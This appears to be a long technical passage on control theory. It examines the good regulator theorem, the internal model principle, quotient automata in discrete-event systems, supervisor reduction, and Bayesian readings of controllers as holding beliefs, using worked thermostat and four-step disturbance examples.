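The proof has two steps. The first shows that under an optimal regulator, each event in the system leads to only one outcome. Suppose that when v = 0 the regulator tosses a coin to choose between u = 0 and u = 1, and that it otherwise sends u = v. The error is then 0 three quarters of the time and −1 the rest of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the regulator instead always sends u = 0 when v = 0, which produces the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero. This works in general because moving probability from a rarer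 outcome to a more common one always lowers the entropy.

An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome. For example, a thermostat with two identical heaters could toss a coin to decide which to turn on. Conant and Ashby call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Removing the coin toss doesn't change the outcome, and it makes the response a function of the system's state, R = h(S). The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators have this form.

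### The gap between the title and the theorem

The title covers every good regulator, but the thermostat with the coin is optimal even though its response is not a function of S. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the theorem doesn't establish what its title claims, even in its own terms. Thobani adds that the regulator without randomness may not be simpler to build, since removing noise can take extra work.

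The abstract also describes the regulator as isomorphic to the system, but the theorem establishes only a function, which can map any or all states to the same value. Thobani imagines a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. The simplest optimal regulator holds the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees. That angle is a constant function of the hole's location, so it counts as a model of it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) likewise says it is unreasonable to call a regulator with a constant response a model.

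At the other extreme, the regulator may pass S through unchanged. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this identity function would count as a model too. The proof lets the regulator's response depend directly on S, so it assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. A regulator with only partial information would have to infer the state from its observations, which most people would call modeling. Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding conditions under which the regulator has to store information from its observations for later use.

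The entropy criterion is also odd because low entropy shows that the regulator controls the outcome, but not that it controls it well. In the four-step example, the command u = v − 5 holds the error at exactly 5, and the entropy is zero, just as it is for u = v. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* mentions a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F. Requiring a particular outcome would easily fix this, but it would not make h any more of a model.

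The most important gap for comparison with the internal model principle is that h has no dynamics. Conant and Ashby allow their variables to include earlier values, so the regulator can have memory. But the theorem does not relate what the system does next to what the regulator does next. Mapping each hour to "morning" or "afternoon" is a valid h, although it is not a homomorphism. The feedforward compensator has no memory and sends u = v. The four-step feedback controller also sends u = v once it has settled at g = 1, so the 1970 definition counts both as models and does not distinguish between them.

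Conant and Ashby preferred regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance directly. They called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because the regulator can respond only after an error occurs, and they concluded that the entropy of the outcome could never reach zero. This is true if no disturbance can be predicted. But the four-step controller needs only one error at g = 1, after which it can generate the correction itself. The internal model principle is about this case, which the 1970 argument leaves out.

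Conant and Ashby knew that isomorphism had so many definitions that an author could make almost any claim and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They still concluded that the brain must model its environment. Thobani lists psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists who have since cited the theorem as proof that good behavior requires an internal model. Seligman, Railton and colleagues appealed to it in 2013, but by a model they meant something that can simulate possible futures, which a function from present states to present responses can't do.

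*The Algorithmic Regulator* proposes a replacement in the spirit of the entropy criterion. A regulator is good if the shortest program that prints the outcomes is shorter with the regulator on than with it off. It contains a model if knowing the regulator's program shortens the shortest description of the world. The resulting theorem bounds the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the outcomes and a prior that favors short programs. This probability is very low if the regulator simplifies the outcomes a lot but shares little information with the world. But such pairs exist. For example, a program that closes a shutter turns a complicated view into darkness, but it contains almost no information about the view.

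### A model as a coarser system

Baltieri and colleagues define a model through dynamics. Let X be the modeled system, with states x and inputs i, and let M be the modeling system. M models X if there is a map f from the states of X to the states of M and, for each state x, a map hₓ from the inputs of X to the inputs of M, such that

f(upd_X(x, i)) = upd_M(f(x), hₓ(i)).

Both maps must also be surjective, which means that every state and every input of M is the image of at least one in X. If X is autonomous, it formally has a single input that never changes. M then has only one input as well, so only an autonomous system can model an autonomous system. The equation becomes

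f(upd_X(x)) = upd_M(f(x)),

which is the condition for a homomorphism. M is then a homomorphic image of X.

Because the equation holds at every step, it also holds over many steps. If X starts in x and M starts in f(x), then after a hundred steps M is in the state that f assigns to X's current state. M therefore predicts whatever features of X the map f keeps, a property that Conant and Ashby's h lacks.

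The map runs from the world to the controller because the controller may keep less detail. In the earlier plant, e = v² − g·u, only the square of the disturbance matters, so once regulation has succeeded, the controller is in the same state for w and −w. The exosystem's state determines the controller's state but not vice versa, so a map from the controller to the world would have to choose between w and −w arbitrarily. Baltieri and colleagues instead assign to each controller state the whole set of world states it might stand for, which lets them give the same maps a Bayesian reading.

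This controller is a homomorphic image under the map τ given earlier for this plant. It would not be a faithful copy in Wonham's sense, because a faithful copy is a homomorphic image in which f merges nothing, and this controller merges w with −w.

Without surjectivity, the definition would rule out almost nothing. The rule J leaves the state (0, 0) where it is, so sending every state of the weather to (0, 0) satisfies the equation. The four-step controller would then be a model of the weather, or of any other autonomous system. Surjectivity rules this out because the map leaves the controller's other states unused.

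The requirement on inputs excludes another kind of trivial model, in which the controller is driven by the rest of the loop but does not predict it. In any closed loop, even one that regulates badly, f can pick out the controller's part of the joint state, and hₓ can supply whatever error the joint state x produces. The equation then holds automatically, because it only restates how the controller behaves. But only one error can occur in each joint state, while the controller by itself would accept any error, so hₓ is not surjective.

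### The whole system or the environment alone

A controller driven by errors cannot model an autonomous system, so Baltieri and colleagues adopt Wonham's feedback assumption, which makes the controller autonomous in the target states. Let A be the set of joint states where the whole system stays once regulation succeeds. Their first theorem is that the controller, restricted to the states it takes in A, models the whole joint system on A.

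The map f is Wonham's γ, which picks out the controller's part of each joint state. It respects the updates for the same reason as in his theorem, and it is surjective because we kept only the controller states that occur in A.

The system that the controller models here includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. This is a weaker result than it sounds, because part of the modeled system is the model. A battery-powered clock on the wall also runs on its own, so by the same proof it models the joint system of weather, room, thermostat and clock. The state of the joint system determines what the clock shows, and the clock's current state determines its later states, even if the clock carries no information about the weather.

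To get a model of the environment alone, Baltieri and colleagues also assume that each environment state occurs in exactly one joint state in A. We can then map each environment state to its joint state, and that joint state to the controller's part. Both maps respect the updates, so the controller is a homomorphic image of the environment. Wonham's internal stability already includes this assumption, so the four-step controller satisfies it at g = 1.

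A small change to the four-step controller makes the assumption fail. Suppose the room has three identical units, each able to heat or cool, and the controller uses them in turn to spread the wear. Its state is now (ŵ, k), where k is the number of the unit in use. The error doesn't depend on k, so ŵ still settles to w at g = 1. After that, the system runs like this:

| Step | w | Controller state (ŵ, k) |
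|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0), 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1), 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0), 3 |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −1), 1 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0), 2 |

At step 4 the disturbance returns to its starting point while the controller is in a different state. The joint system repeats only after 12 steps, and each of the four environment states occurs with all three values of k. The controller also has 12 states in A, so it is an exact copy of the joint system. But it does not model the environment alone, because no map from four states can reach all twelve.

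This is a strange result, since ŵ equals w throughout. The definition requires the whole controller to be a coarser version of the environment, but this controller is finer because it also includes k. Forgetting k gives a homomorphism from the controller onto the environment, so by the definition the environment is a model of the controller. Merging the controller states that differ only in k would restore the expected result, but then the model would be something inside the controller, and an analyst would have to decide which states to merge. Spreading the wear is a sensible engineering goal, but this regulator is not a model in Conant and Ashby's sense either, because the current disturbance doesn't determine which unit responds.

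Baltieri and colleagues call the additional assumption "quite strong" and hard to motivate in practice. This seems too harsh for stable linear loops, which have only one steady response to a given disturbance. The assumption fails when something in the loop runs on its own schedule, as the rotation among the units does.

The assumption is also stronger than necessary. The theorem only requires that each environment state determine the controller's state, even if other parts of the system vary freely. Suppose the plant includes a ceiling fan that turns at its own pace without affecting the temperature. Each environment state then occurs with many fan positions, and so in many joint states. But if each environment state still determines the controller's state, we can map environment states directly to controller states. At the next step, the new environment state determines the new controller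 state, so this map respects the updates and the controller still models the environment.

Baltieri and colleagues regard their first theorem as the stronger of the two because it needs fewer assumptions, which does make it more general. But concluding that a regulator holds information about the outside world requires the second theorem, or at least the weaker condition that the environment determines the controller's state.

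### The one-state image

Even a controller that models only the environment may hold no information about it. Let M have a single state, m, which its update rule leaves unchanged, and let X be any autonomous system with at least one state. Define f(x) = m for every x. Updating X and then applying f gives m, as does applying f and then updating M. Also, f is surjective, and each system has only one input. So M is a homomorphic image of every such X.

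Baltieri and colleagues call such models trivial. The map sends every state of X to m, so the state of M gives no information about the state of X. M's predictions are always correct, but only because M always predicts that it will still be in state m.

The model guaranteed by the theorem about only the environment can be trivial. For the earlier plant in which every four-step disturbance cancels itself, a controller that is permanently off regulates perfectly. It has one state and runs on its own, and after two steps the environment's state determines the joint state. All the theorem's assumptions hold, so the controller is a model of the environment.

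How much a controller can merge depends on both the environment and the plant. The update rule limits the possible images. If we merge w = (1, 0) with (0, 1), we must also merge their successors, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and continuing in this way merges all four states. If we merge (1, 0) with (−1, 0), we must merge (0, 1) with (0, −1), and there it stops. So the four-state cycle has only three images, with four, two and one states. The plant then determines which of these are detailed enough for a controller that has to generate its commands by itself:

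| Error, with g = 1 | Commands needed | States needed | Environment states merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| v − u | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 4 | none |
| v² − u | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | w with −w |
| v(t) + v(t−2) − u | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | all |

The environment is the same in all three rows. A controller has to distinguish two of the environment's states only if they call for different commands, now or later. *The internal model principle* summarizes the abstract theorem as the claim that the controller and its environment are isomorphic at some level of coarse-graining. Since any two autonomous systems are isomorphic once we merge all the states of each into one, this claim is informative only if it specifies the level.

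## Quotient automata in discrete-event systems

For a finite system, a simple algorithm from the theory of discrete-event systems can find how much detail a model needs. Discrete-event systems change state when something happens, such as a part arriving at a machine. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) mentions applications in manufacturing, traffic, database management and logistics. A supervisor watches the events and can disable controllable ones, such as a machine starting a job, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down. It must keep the sequence of events within a specification while disabling as little as possible. Ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states, so engineers have a practical reason to merge states.

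### Which states can merge

The equivalence kernel of a function f is the relation that holds between two states when f gives them the same value. It sorts the states into blocks. For the map from the 24-hour clock to the 12-hour dial, each block is a pair of hours, such as 3:00 and 15:00.

A congruence sorts states into blocks so that any two states in the same block have successors that also share a block. On a 24-hour clock, pairing each hour with the one twelve hours later gives a congruence. Dividing the hours into morning and afternoon does not, because 10 a.m. and 11 a.m. are both in the morning, but the hours that follow them, 11 a.m. and noon, are in different blocks.

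Given a congruence, the quotient automaton has one state for each block, and its rule maps each block to the one containing its members' successors.

Every homomorphic image is a quotient, apart from the names of the states. Let f be a homomorphism from X onto M, and suppose that f(x) = f(x′). Then

f(upd_X(x)) = upd_M(f(x)) = upd_M(f(x′)) = f(upd_X(x′)).

The successors of x and x′ therefore also have the same value, so the kernel of f is a congruence. Matching each block with the value f takes on it gives an isomorphism between the quotient and M. Conversely, for any congruence, the map from each state to its block is a homomorphism. So we can find every model of a finite autonomous system, in Baltieri and colleagues' sense, by listing its congruences.

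### The observer algorithm

Usually only some feature of the system matters, such as the disturbance it produces. Call this feature the output. Lawford, Wonham and Ostroff (1994), in *State-Event Observers for Labeled Transition Systems*, define the observer as the coarsest congruence that never merges states with different outputs. This observer is a way of sorting states, unlike the observers discussed earlier, which are systems that produce estimates. The following procedure finds it:

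1. Put all states with the same output in one block.
2. If the successors of a block's members lie in different blocks, split the block accordingly.
3. Repeat step 2 until no block splits.

Each split is necessary because no congruence that preserves the output could keep those states together. When the splitting stops, the partition is a congruence, so it must be the coarsest one. According to Lawford and colleagues, it represents the minimum information about the current state needed to predict all future outputs. They also cite a fast version of the algorithm whose running time grows as m log n for n states and m transitions.

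Suppose the only output of a 24-hour clock is a chime at noon and midnight. The procedure starts with two blocks, one with the two chiming hours and one with the other 22. It then splits off 11:00 and 23:00, which come just before a chime, then 10:00 and 22:00, and so on. It ends with twelve pairs, one for each hour on a 12-hour dial. If the clock chimes only at noon, each of the 24 hours ends up in its own block. So even an output with only two values can require a detailed model.

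In the four-step cycle, suppose the output is the disturbance w₁, which runs 1, 0, −1, 0. The first step groups (0, 1) and (0, −1) in one block because both give 0. Their successors, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), give different outputs, so the block splits and all four states are separate. If the disturbance is w₁² instead, it runs 1, 0, 1, 0, and the first step gives two blocks, {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (0, −1)}. Each block leads to the other, so neither splits, and the quotient has two alternating states.

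### The internal model principle from kernels

Wonham and Cai (2019) derive the internal model principle from these tools in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*. Their opening chapter, *Algebraic Preliminaries*, uses kernels to represent the information in a feedback loop. The theorem is the same one by Wonham that appears in the section on sets and functions, but kernels make its structure easier to see.

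Let γ again map each joint state to the controller's part of it. The feedback assumption is that if two zero-error states have the same controller part, so do their successors. The kernel of γ is therefore a congruence on the attractor, where the system stays forever with zero error. The controller's rule is that of the corresponding quotient.

If we run the observer algorithm on the attractor with γ as the output, it stops at once, because the kernel of γ is already a congruence. Wonham's detectability assumption is that this observer merges no states, so γ is one-to-one and the copy is faithful.

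Without detectability, the controller runs a quotient of the exosystem, which Wonham calls its "observable factor". For the disturbance 1, 0, 1, 0, the controller needs two states, as in the previous section. It also can't have more than two on the attractor if the plant is a bare gain, the controller receives only the error, and the exosystem's state alone determines the controller's long-run state. This is because the exosystem states w and −w produce the same disturbance forever, so a controller that starts from the same state in both cases receives the same errors and can't distinguish them.

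A complete two-state regulator exists if g = 1 and the disturbance is known to alternate between 0 and 1. The controller has a state m, either 0 or 1, which it sends as its command. It switches m when the error is zero and otherwise leaves m unchanged. If m starts out wrong, the disturbance changes while m stays the same, so m is right at the next step and the error is zero from then on.

If the amplitude can vary, the observer stores two numbers, w₁² and w₂², instead of having two states. It then merges w with −w, and also merges states such as (1, 2) and (1, −2), which lie on different trajectories of the exosystem but both produce the disturbance 1, 4, 1, 4.

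### What event labels add

In a discrete-event system, several events may be possible in the same state, so a model also has to match the events. Lawford and colleagues extend homomorphisms to such systems by requiring that, for every event, the moves available in a state match those available in its image. The observer then has to preserve future events as well as future outputs.

To see the effect, label each step of the four-step cycle by whether v falls or rises:

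| w | v | Next event |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | fall |
| (0, 1) | 0 | fall |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | rise |
| (0, −1) | 0 | rise |

Now w and −w can't merge, even if the output is v², because one allows a fall and the other a rise. The labels alone separate all four states. They also rule out the one-state image, which would have to allow both events all the time. But labels help only if they vary. If every step is labelled "tick", the one-state image is still a model.

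Lawford and colleagues also prove that two systems match in their outputs and events if and only if they share a homomorphic image that preserves both. For deterministic systems like those here, matching means producing the same sequences. This result applies to the previous section's controller, which used three heating and cooling units in turn. That controller had twelve states, so it was not a homomorphic image of the four-state environment. But if its output is its total command, and the environment's output is the command that regulation requires, the two produce the same sequence once the error is zero. They therefore share an image, the four-step cycle.

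Requiring this shared image is weaker than Baltieri and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't need their assumption that each environment state occurs in only one joint state. The image is also nontrivial whenever the required command varies, since it has to preserve the command. The theorem concerns matching behavior in general, and regulation matters only because it forces the command to match the disturbance. A music box that happened to play 1, 0, −1, 0 would share the same image with the environment without regulating anything.

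### Supervisors that keep only what affects control

A supervisor must allow every uncontrollable event that the plant can produce, but it may also allow events that the plant can't produce, because this has no effect. *A Generalized Theory on Supervisor Reduction* (Su and Wonham, 2018) points out that a supervisor contains information about which events to enable or disable and about how the plant evolves. Some of the information about the plant's evolution may be redundant, because the plant already carries it.

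Engineers remove the redundancy mainly so that people can check the supervisor. Su (2016), in *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?*, describes the goal as making the supervisor "comprehensible to a layman". Vaz and Wonham published the first journal paper on supervisor reduction in 1986. Su and Wonham (2004), in *Supervisor Reduction for Discrete-Event Systems*, later gave a polynomial-time reduction algorithm and proved that finding the smallest equivalent supervisor is NP-hard.

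The 2018 paper illustrates the idea with a water tank. Water flows in at a constant rate, and a valve at the bottom is either open or closed. The supervisor sees readings of the water level and must prevent it from becoming extremely high. It can't disable a rise in the water, but it can disable closing the valve. The supervisor that Su and Wonham derive has four states. Going by the events that each state allows, they correspond to the latest reading:

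| Latest reading | Closing the valve |
|---|---|
| None yet | Not possible in the plant |
| Low | Allowed |
| Medium | Allowed |
| High | Disabled |

Su and Wonham's criterion allows two states to merge if neither disables an event that the other enables, and if each event leads them to states that can also merge. A further condition about completed tasks causes no conflict here. The first three states can therefore become one, which leaves a two-state supervisor that records only whether the latest reading was high.

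This supervisor is a poor model of the tank. In its merged state, it allows a high reading directly after a low one, which the plant can't produce. This would be wrong as a prediction, but it never leads to a wrong control decision.

The reduction is also not unique. The "none yet" state could merge with "high" instead, which would also leave two states, since the valve can't close before the first reading. So "none yet" is compatible with both "low" and "high", although those two aren't compatible with each other. The observer algorithm's reduction is always unique, because having the same future outputs is an equivalence relation and there is only one coarsest congruence. A supervisor may have several smallest versions, each merging different states.

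Supervisor reduction is a design method that removes states from a working supervisor. It does not show that the supervisor must model the plant. If the specification only forbids one controllable event at all times, a supervisor with a single state is enough. Su and Wonham prove that any working supervisor can be used to construct a larger one, called SUPER, whose states can be merged to produce every equivalent supervisor without superfluous transitions. But this result limits the ways to implement a given control policy, and it allows merging states whenever the difference between them doesn't affect control. The observer algorithm is also a method of calculation. The necessity theorems in this area are Wonham's and the result about shared images, which applies when a controller has to generate a particular command sequence by itself.

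### Regulating events instead of trajectories

In all these results, the controller still has to produce the right signal at every step. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre and his coauthors call this trajectory regulation and contrast it with event regulation, where only certain events have to be right, such as the moments when a pendulum crosses its lowest point or a neuron fires. They turn to event regulation because exact regulation needs an exactly calibrated model, and a variable environment such as a biological synapse may have no true parameter values to calibrate to.

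In one simulation, a neuron fires when it shouldn't because it receives unwanted input from another neuron through a synapse. The controller is an inhibitory synapse with the same equations as the disturbing synapse but somewhat wrong parameters. The two currents don't cancel exactly, so the neuron's voltage doesn't follow its undisturbed course, but all four unwanted spikes disappear. The method works for a range of parameter errors. The controller directly measures the voltage of the neuron sending the unwanted input, so the control is feedforward.

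Even the simplest compensator can succeed if only errors above a threshold count. At g = 0.5, the memoryless compensator from the thermostat example leaves errors of 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0. If an event is an error larger than 0.6 in magnitude, this compensator prevents all events, whereas without it the errors would reach 1. The case for a necessary internal model is therefore weaker for event regulation than for trajectory regulation.

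The second example is a pendulum driven by two motors. A circuit of four simulated neurons produces bursts that drive the motors, and feedback advances or delays the bursts to keep them in step with the pendulum. The neurons' voltages are not directly related to the pendulum's angle, and adjusting two parameters is enough to set the duration and frequency of the bursts. Sepulchre and his coauthors still call this circuit an internal model, because it reproduces the sequence of events.

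The circuit is not simply a quotient of the pendulum. The order of the crossings has a two-state quotient, because a swinging pendulum crosses alternately to the left and to the right, but this quotient omits the time between crossings, which the motors need. If we instead record which side the pendulum is on at each moment, the two blocks don't form a congruence, because, as with "morning", you can't tell from the side alone when it will change.

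Sepulchre and his coauthors also question whether a model should run on its own. An autonomous oscillator that starts late stays late, while the effect of initial conditions can fade in an excitable system, which rests until something triggers it. They describe a 1995 experiment in which Mainen and Sejnowski stimulated the same cortical neuron 25 times. Under a constant current, only the first few spikes came at the same times in each trial, but spike times were highly reliable when the current fluctuated identically in every trial. A reliable generator of events may therefore need external triggers, which Wonham's feedback assumption excludes while the error is zero. No necessity theorem has been proved here yet, and Sepulchre and his coauthors say that no theory of event regulation exists.

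### What a quotient preserves and erases

A quotient from the observer algorithm preserves the chosen output at every future step, along with the possible events if the system has labels. It erases every difference between states that never affects that output or those events. For a regulator, the relevant output is the command that the plant requires, so the erased differences can matter when the plant changes. Suppose the two-state controller has been regulating e = v² − u and the plant changes to e = v − u. The required command is now 1, 0, −1, 0, but the controller can send only 0 or 1. Starting from m = 1 and v = 1, its errors repeat 0, 0, −2, −1. Giving its two states different commands wouldn't fix this, because a two-state machine running on its own repeats after at most two steps, so the controller would need more states. A controller that had kept the full four-step rule would need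 only a new readout and a way to correct its phase if it was half a cycle off.

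## Consistent beliefs attributed by an observer

In a quotient, each controller state stands for a block of environment states. An observer can read that block as the belief that the environment is currently somewhere inside it. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) works out which readings of this kind make sense. It requires the attributed beliefs to change as sound reasoning from the incoming signals would change them, but doesn't require the controller to behave like a coarser version of the environment.

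The approach comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer chooses to treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires in order to explain what it does.

### Interpretation maps

An interpretation in the 2021 sense has two parts, and the observer chooses both. The model describes how a hidden state of the world changes and what signals it produces. The interpretation map assigns a probability distribution over the hidden states to each state of the machine. The interpretation is consistent if Bayes' theorem and the machine's own dynamics lead to the same belief:

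```
  belief at y  -- Bayes' theorem, given s -->  belief at y'
       ^                                            ^
       |                                            |
       y  --------- machine receives s --------->   y'
```

Suppose a machine counts the heads and tails of a coin, starting each count at 1. An observer can consistently interpret the two counts as a distribution over the coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer can also consistently interpret them as beliefs about which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that does so 25% of the time. Each head then triples the odds in favor of the first coin, and each tail divides them by three. After seven heads and five tails, the first interpretation gives an expected chance of heads of 8/14, or about 57%, while the second gives odds of 9 to 1 that the coin is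 the one that favors heads.

Nothing in the machine's dynamics shows which reading is correct. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor leave open whether something outside the machine, such as the designer's intention, could settle it. The attributed beliefs don't have to be true. If someone feeds the machine heads and tails in strict alternation, both readings remain consistent, although both rest on the false assumption that the tosses are independent.

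But consistency does rule out some interpretations. If a finite machine moves at random, so that any state can follow any other whatever the signal, its only consistent interpretations are trivial. Bayes' theorem gives one new belief for each possible signal, and the machine might then be in any of its states, so all of them must carry that same belief.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act. The system's actions must also be the best ones given the beliefs attributed to it.

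### Beliefs as sets

The good regulator theorem that Virgo and colleagues proved in 2025 represents beliefs as sets instead of probabilities. A belief is the set of environment states that the observer takes the controller to consider possible.

At each step, a controller in state x sends the command r(x). The environment, in state z, responds to a command a by moving to a new state z′ and producing a signal s, which we write as f(z, a) = (z′, s). The controller then moves to next(x, s). Someone who knew only that the environment was in the set B, and who then sent a and received s, could conclude that the new state lies in

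update(B, a, s) = { z′ : f(z, a) = (z′, s) for some z in B }.

In other words, discard the states in B that would have produced a different signal, and move the rest forward by one step.

A belief map ψ assigns a set of environment states to each controller state. It is consistent if, for every controller state x and every signal s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(next(x, s)).

The condition uses ⊆ instead of = to allow forgetting. The new belief may include states the evidence has ruled out, but it must include every state the evidence allows. If no state in ψ(x) could have produced s, the signal is "subjectively impossible". The left side is then empty, so the condition holds whatever state the controller enters next.

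For the four-step example at g = 1, the environment's state is w and the signal is the error:

f(w, a) = (Jw, w₁ − a)

r(ŵ) = ŵ₁

next(ŵ, e) = Jŵ + (0, 1)·e

Because the command is ŵ₁, an error of e means that w₁ = ŵ₁ + e. Each error therefore reveals w₁ exactly but gives no information about w₂.

### The good regulator theorem for embodied agents

Virgo and colleagues define regulation with a good set G, which contains the acceptable joint states of controller and environment. G can describe the environment, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C, or the controller itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A regulating set R is a non-empty, forward-closed subset of G. The controller is a good regulator if such a set exists.

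This is a weak requirement, because a regulating set guarantees success only from the starting points inside it. For example, a controller that is always off is a good regulator of the four-step disturbance, even if only zero error is acceptable. The exosystem might start at (0, 0), where there is no disturbance, and that single joint state is a regulating set.

Now define two maps from the two sets:

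ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

φ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in G }

The observer reads ψ(x) as what the controller believes in state x, and φ(x) as the environment states that would satisfy its goal. The theorem is that R is a regulating set for G if and only if

- ψ is a consistent belief map, with the environment itself as the model,
- ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x, so the controller always believes that its goal is satisfied, and
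- ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x.

In the proof, these conditions correspond to the three parts of the definition of a regulating set. R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(x) is non-empty, and R ⊆ G exactly when ψ(x) ⊆ φ(x) for every x.

The remaining condition is forward-closure. R is forward-closed if, whenever y is in ψ(x) and the environment responds to r(x) with the signal s and the new state y′, the pair (next(x, s), y′) is also in R. This means y′ is in ψ(next(x, s)). For fixed x and s, the states y′ that can arise this way are exactly those in update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So R is forward-closed exactly when update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(next(x, s)) for every x and s, which is the definition of consistency.

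The proof doesn't construct anything inside the controller. R is a list of pairs, and ψ is the same list sorted by controller state. The theorem therefore doesn't require error feedback, robustness or detectability, and also applies to controllers that observe only part of their environment.

### When only zero error is good

Suppose that G contains only the joint states with zero error, so that w₁ = ŵ₁. As in the earlier finite version of the example, a trajectory stays in G only if ŵ = w. These states therefore form the largest regulating set, and

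ψ(ŵ) = { ŵ }.

Each belief is a single state. An observer interprets the controller as being certain of w and expecting zero error. When the error is zero, the update gives {Jŵ}, which matches the controller's move to Jŵ.

Any other error is subjectively impossible. The run from the first section starts with w = (1, 0) and ŵ = (0, 0), so the observer initially attributes to the controller the false belief that w = (0, 0), and the first error is 1. The controller then moves to (0, 1), which happens to be the true next state of the exosystem, so its belief is correct from then on. The consistency condition does not explain this correction, because it would also hold for an oscillator that ignored its errors and followed J forever, and this oscillator would have the same beliefs. The oscillator would also count as a good regulator, because it succeeds if it starts in the right state.

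### When errors up to 1 are good

Now suppose that any error between −1 and 1 is acceptable. Since a mismatch w − ŵ = (a, b) produces errors of a, then −b, then zero, the largest regulating set contains the joint states in which both coordinates of the mismatch are at most 1 in magnitude. Each belief is now a square centered on ŵ:

ψ(ŵ) = { w : |w₁ − ŵ₁| ≤ 1 and |w₂ − ŵ₂| ≤ 1 }.

Here are the first two steps of the same run:

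| t | ŵ | Belief about w | Error | What the belief and error imply about the next w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | w₁ from −1 to 1, w₂ from −1 to 1 | 1 | w₁ from −1 to 1, w₂ = 1 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | w₁ from −1 to 1, w₂ from 0 to 2 | 0 | w₁ from −2 to 0, w₂ = 0 |

The first error, which was impossible under the stricter goal, now narrows the square to a line segment. The controller then moves to (0, 1), whose belief is a full square again. This square contains the segment, so the map is consistent, but the new belief no longer includes what the error showed about w₂. Someone who forgot nothing would know w exactly after the second error.

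The forgetting is unavoidable for this choice of R, because the controller can be in state (0, 1) either at the start or after many steps, and ψ has to assign the same belief in both cases. If we add a counter k that counts from 0 to 2 and then stops, an observer can assign a square to states with k = 0, a segment to those with k = 1 and a single point to those with k = 2. Nothing is then forgotten unless an impossible error occurs. The counter doesn't affect the commands, so the controller regulates exactly as before, but the beliefs attributed to it are sharper.

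### What the observer supplies

The two cases have the same controller, environment and run, and differ only in the goal, which the observer chose. The choice of regulating set also affects which beliefs the observer attributes to the controller. The states with ŵ = w are also a regulating set under the looser goal, so an observer who tolerates errors up to 1 may still read the controller as certain. A larger regulating set gives vaguer beliefs, but they hold from more starting points.

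This flexibility lets the theorem cover the noisy regulator that Wonham's theorem excluded. The noise is again at most 0.1 in either direction, and all its future values are now part of the environment's state. The joint states in which both coordinates of w − ŵ are at most 0.1 in magnitude form a forward-closed set, on which the error never exceeds 0.2. So an observer can attribute to the controller consistent beliefs that locate w to within 0.1 in each coordinate, although the controller keeps reacting to its errors.

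The plant's gain can also be part of the environment's state. Suppose g is fixed somewhere between 0 and 2, and only zero error is good. The largest regulating set now consists of the states with w = g·ŵ, so

ψ(ŵ) = { (g·ŵ, g) : 0 < g < 2 }.

The belief attributed to the controller in state (1, 0) allows both w = (1, 0) with a nominal plant and w = (0.5, 0) with a plant at half strength. The expected error is zero in every case the belief allows, so no expected observation can distinguish between them. The belief determines only the ratio w/g, the correction the plant requires, as in the nonlinear version of the principle.

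The attributed model also covers commands that the controller would never send, since f(w, a) is defined for every a. But the consistency condition uses f only for the command r(x) and the states in ψ(x). In the zero-error case, it uses f only for commands that exactly cancel the disturbance. An observer could replace the model with one in which every other command destroys the heater, and the same beliefs would remain consistent. So anything the model implies about untried commands comes from the observer. A wider regulating set constrains more of the model. If errors up to 1 are acceptable, the condition uses f for every command within 1 of w₁.

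Beliefs that an observer infers from actions can mix information with goals in another way. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider agents that try to succeed at least once. Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that an agent has already succeeded. Action A would bring a second success if it has, and action B would bring its first if it hasn't. The agent can't tell which is true, but it should choose B, because A could only add a success that it no longer needs. An observer can therefore interpret the agent as assuming that it hasn't succeeded yet, even though it probably has.

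### Homomorphic models as beliefs

Baltieri and colleagues connect these beliefs to the homomorphic models of the earlier section. Suppose M models an autonomous system X through a map μ that respects the two update rules. The observer can read each state m as the belief

ψ(m) = { x : μ(x) = m }.

After one step, every x in this set moves to a state whose image is the successor of m. The belief therefore updates correctly, and every homomorphic model of an autonomous system gives a consistent belief map.

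For the two-state controller of the squared disturbance, the beliefs are the two blocks that the observer algorithm found, {(1, 0), (−1, 0)} in state 1 and {(0, 1), (0, −1)} in state 0.

Beliefs obtained in this way are special in two respects. They are disjoint, because μ sends each environment state to only one m. They also change without using any observations, because M must be autonomous too.

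It may seem odd to count ignoring observations as sound reasoning, because if the two-state controller could see that w was (1, 0), it ought to conclude that the next state is (0, 1) and not (0, −1). Baltieri and colleagues avoid this problem by making the attributed model less precise, so that (1, 0) may be followed by any state in the next block. Even a perfect view of w would then not help to predict which one comes next. The 2025 good regulator theorem keeps the model exact and instead allows the controller to discard information from its observations.

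The squares in the four-step example have neither special property, because those around (0, 0) and (0, 1) overlap and the beliefs move with the errors. No homomorphism from the exosystem to the controller could produce these beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that Bayesian interpretations are a more general notion of model than the one in the internal model principle.

### The doorstop and the detective

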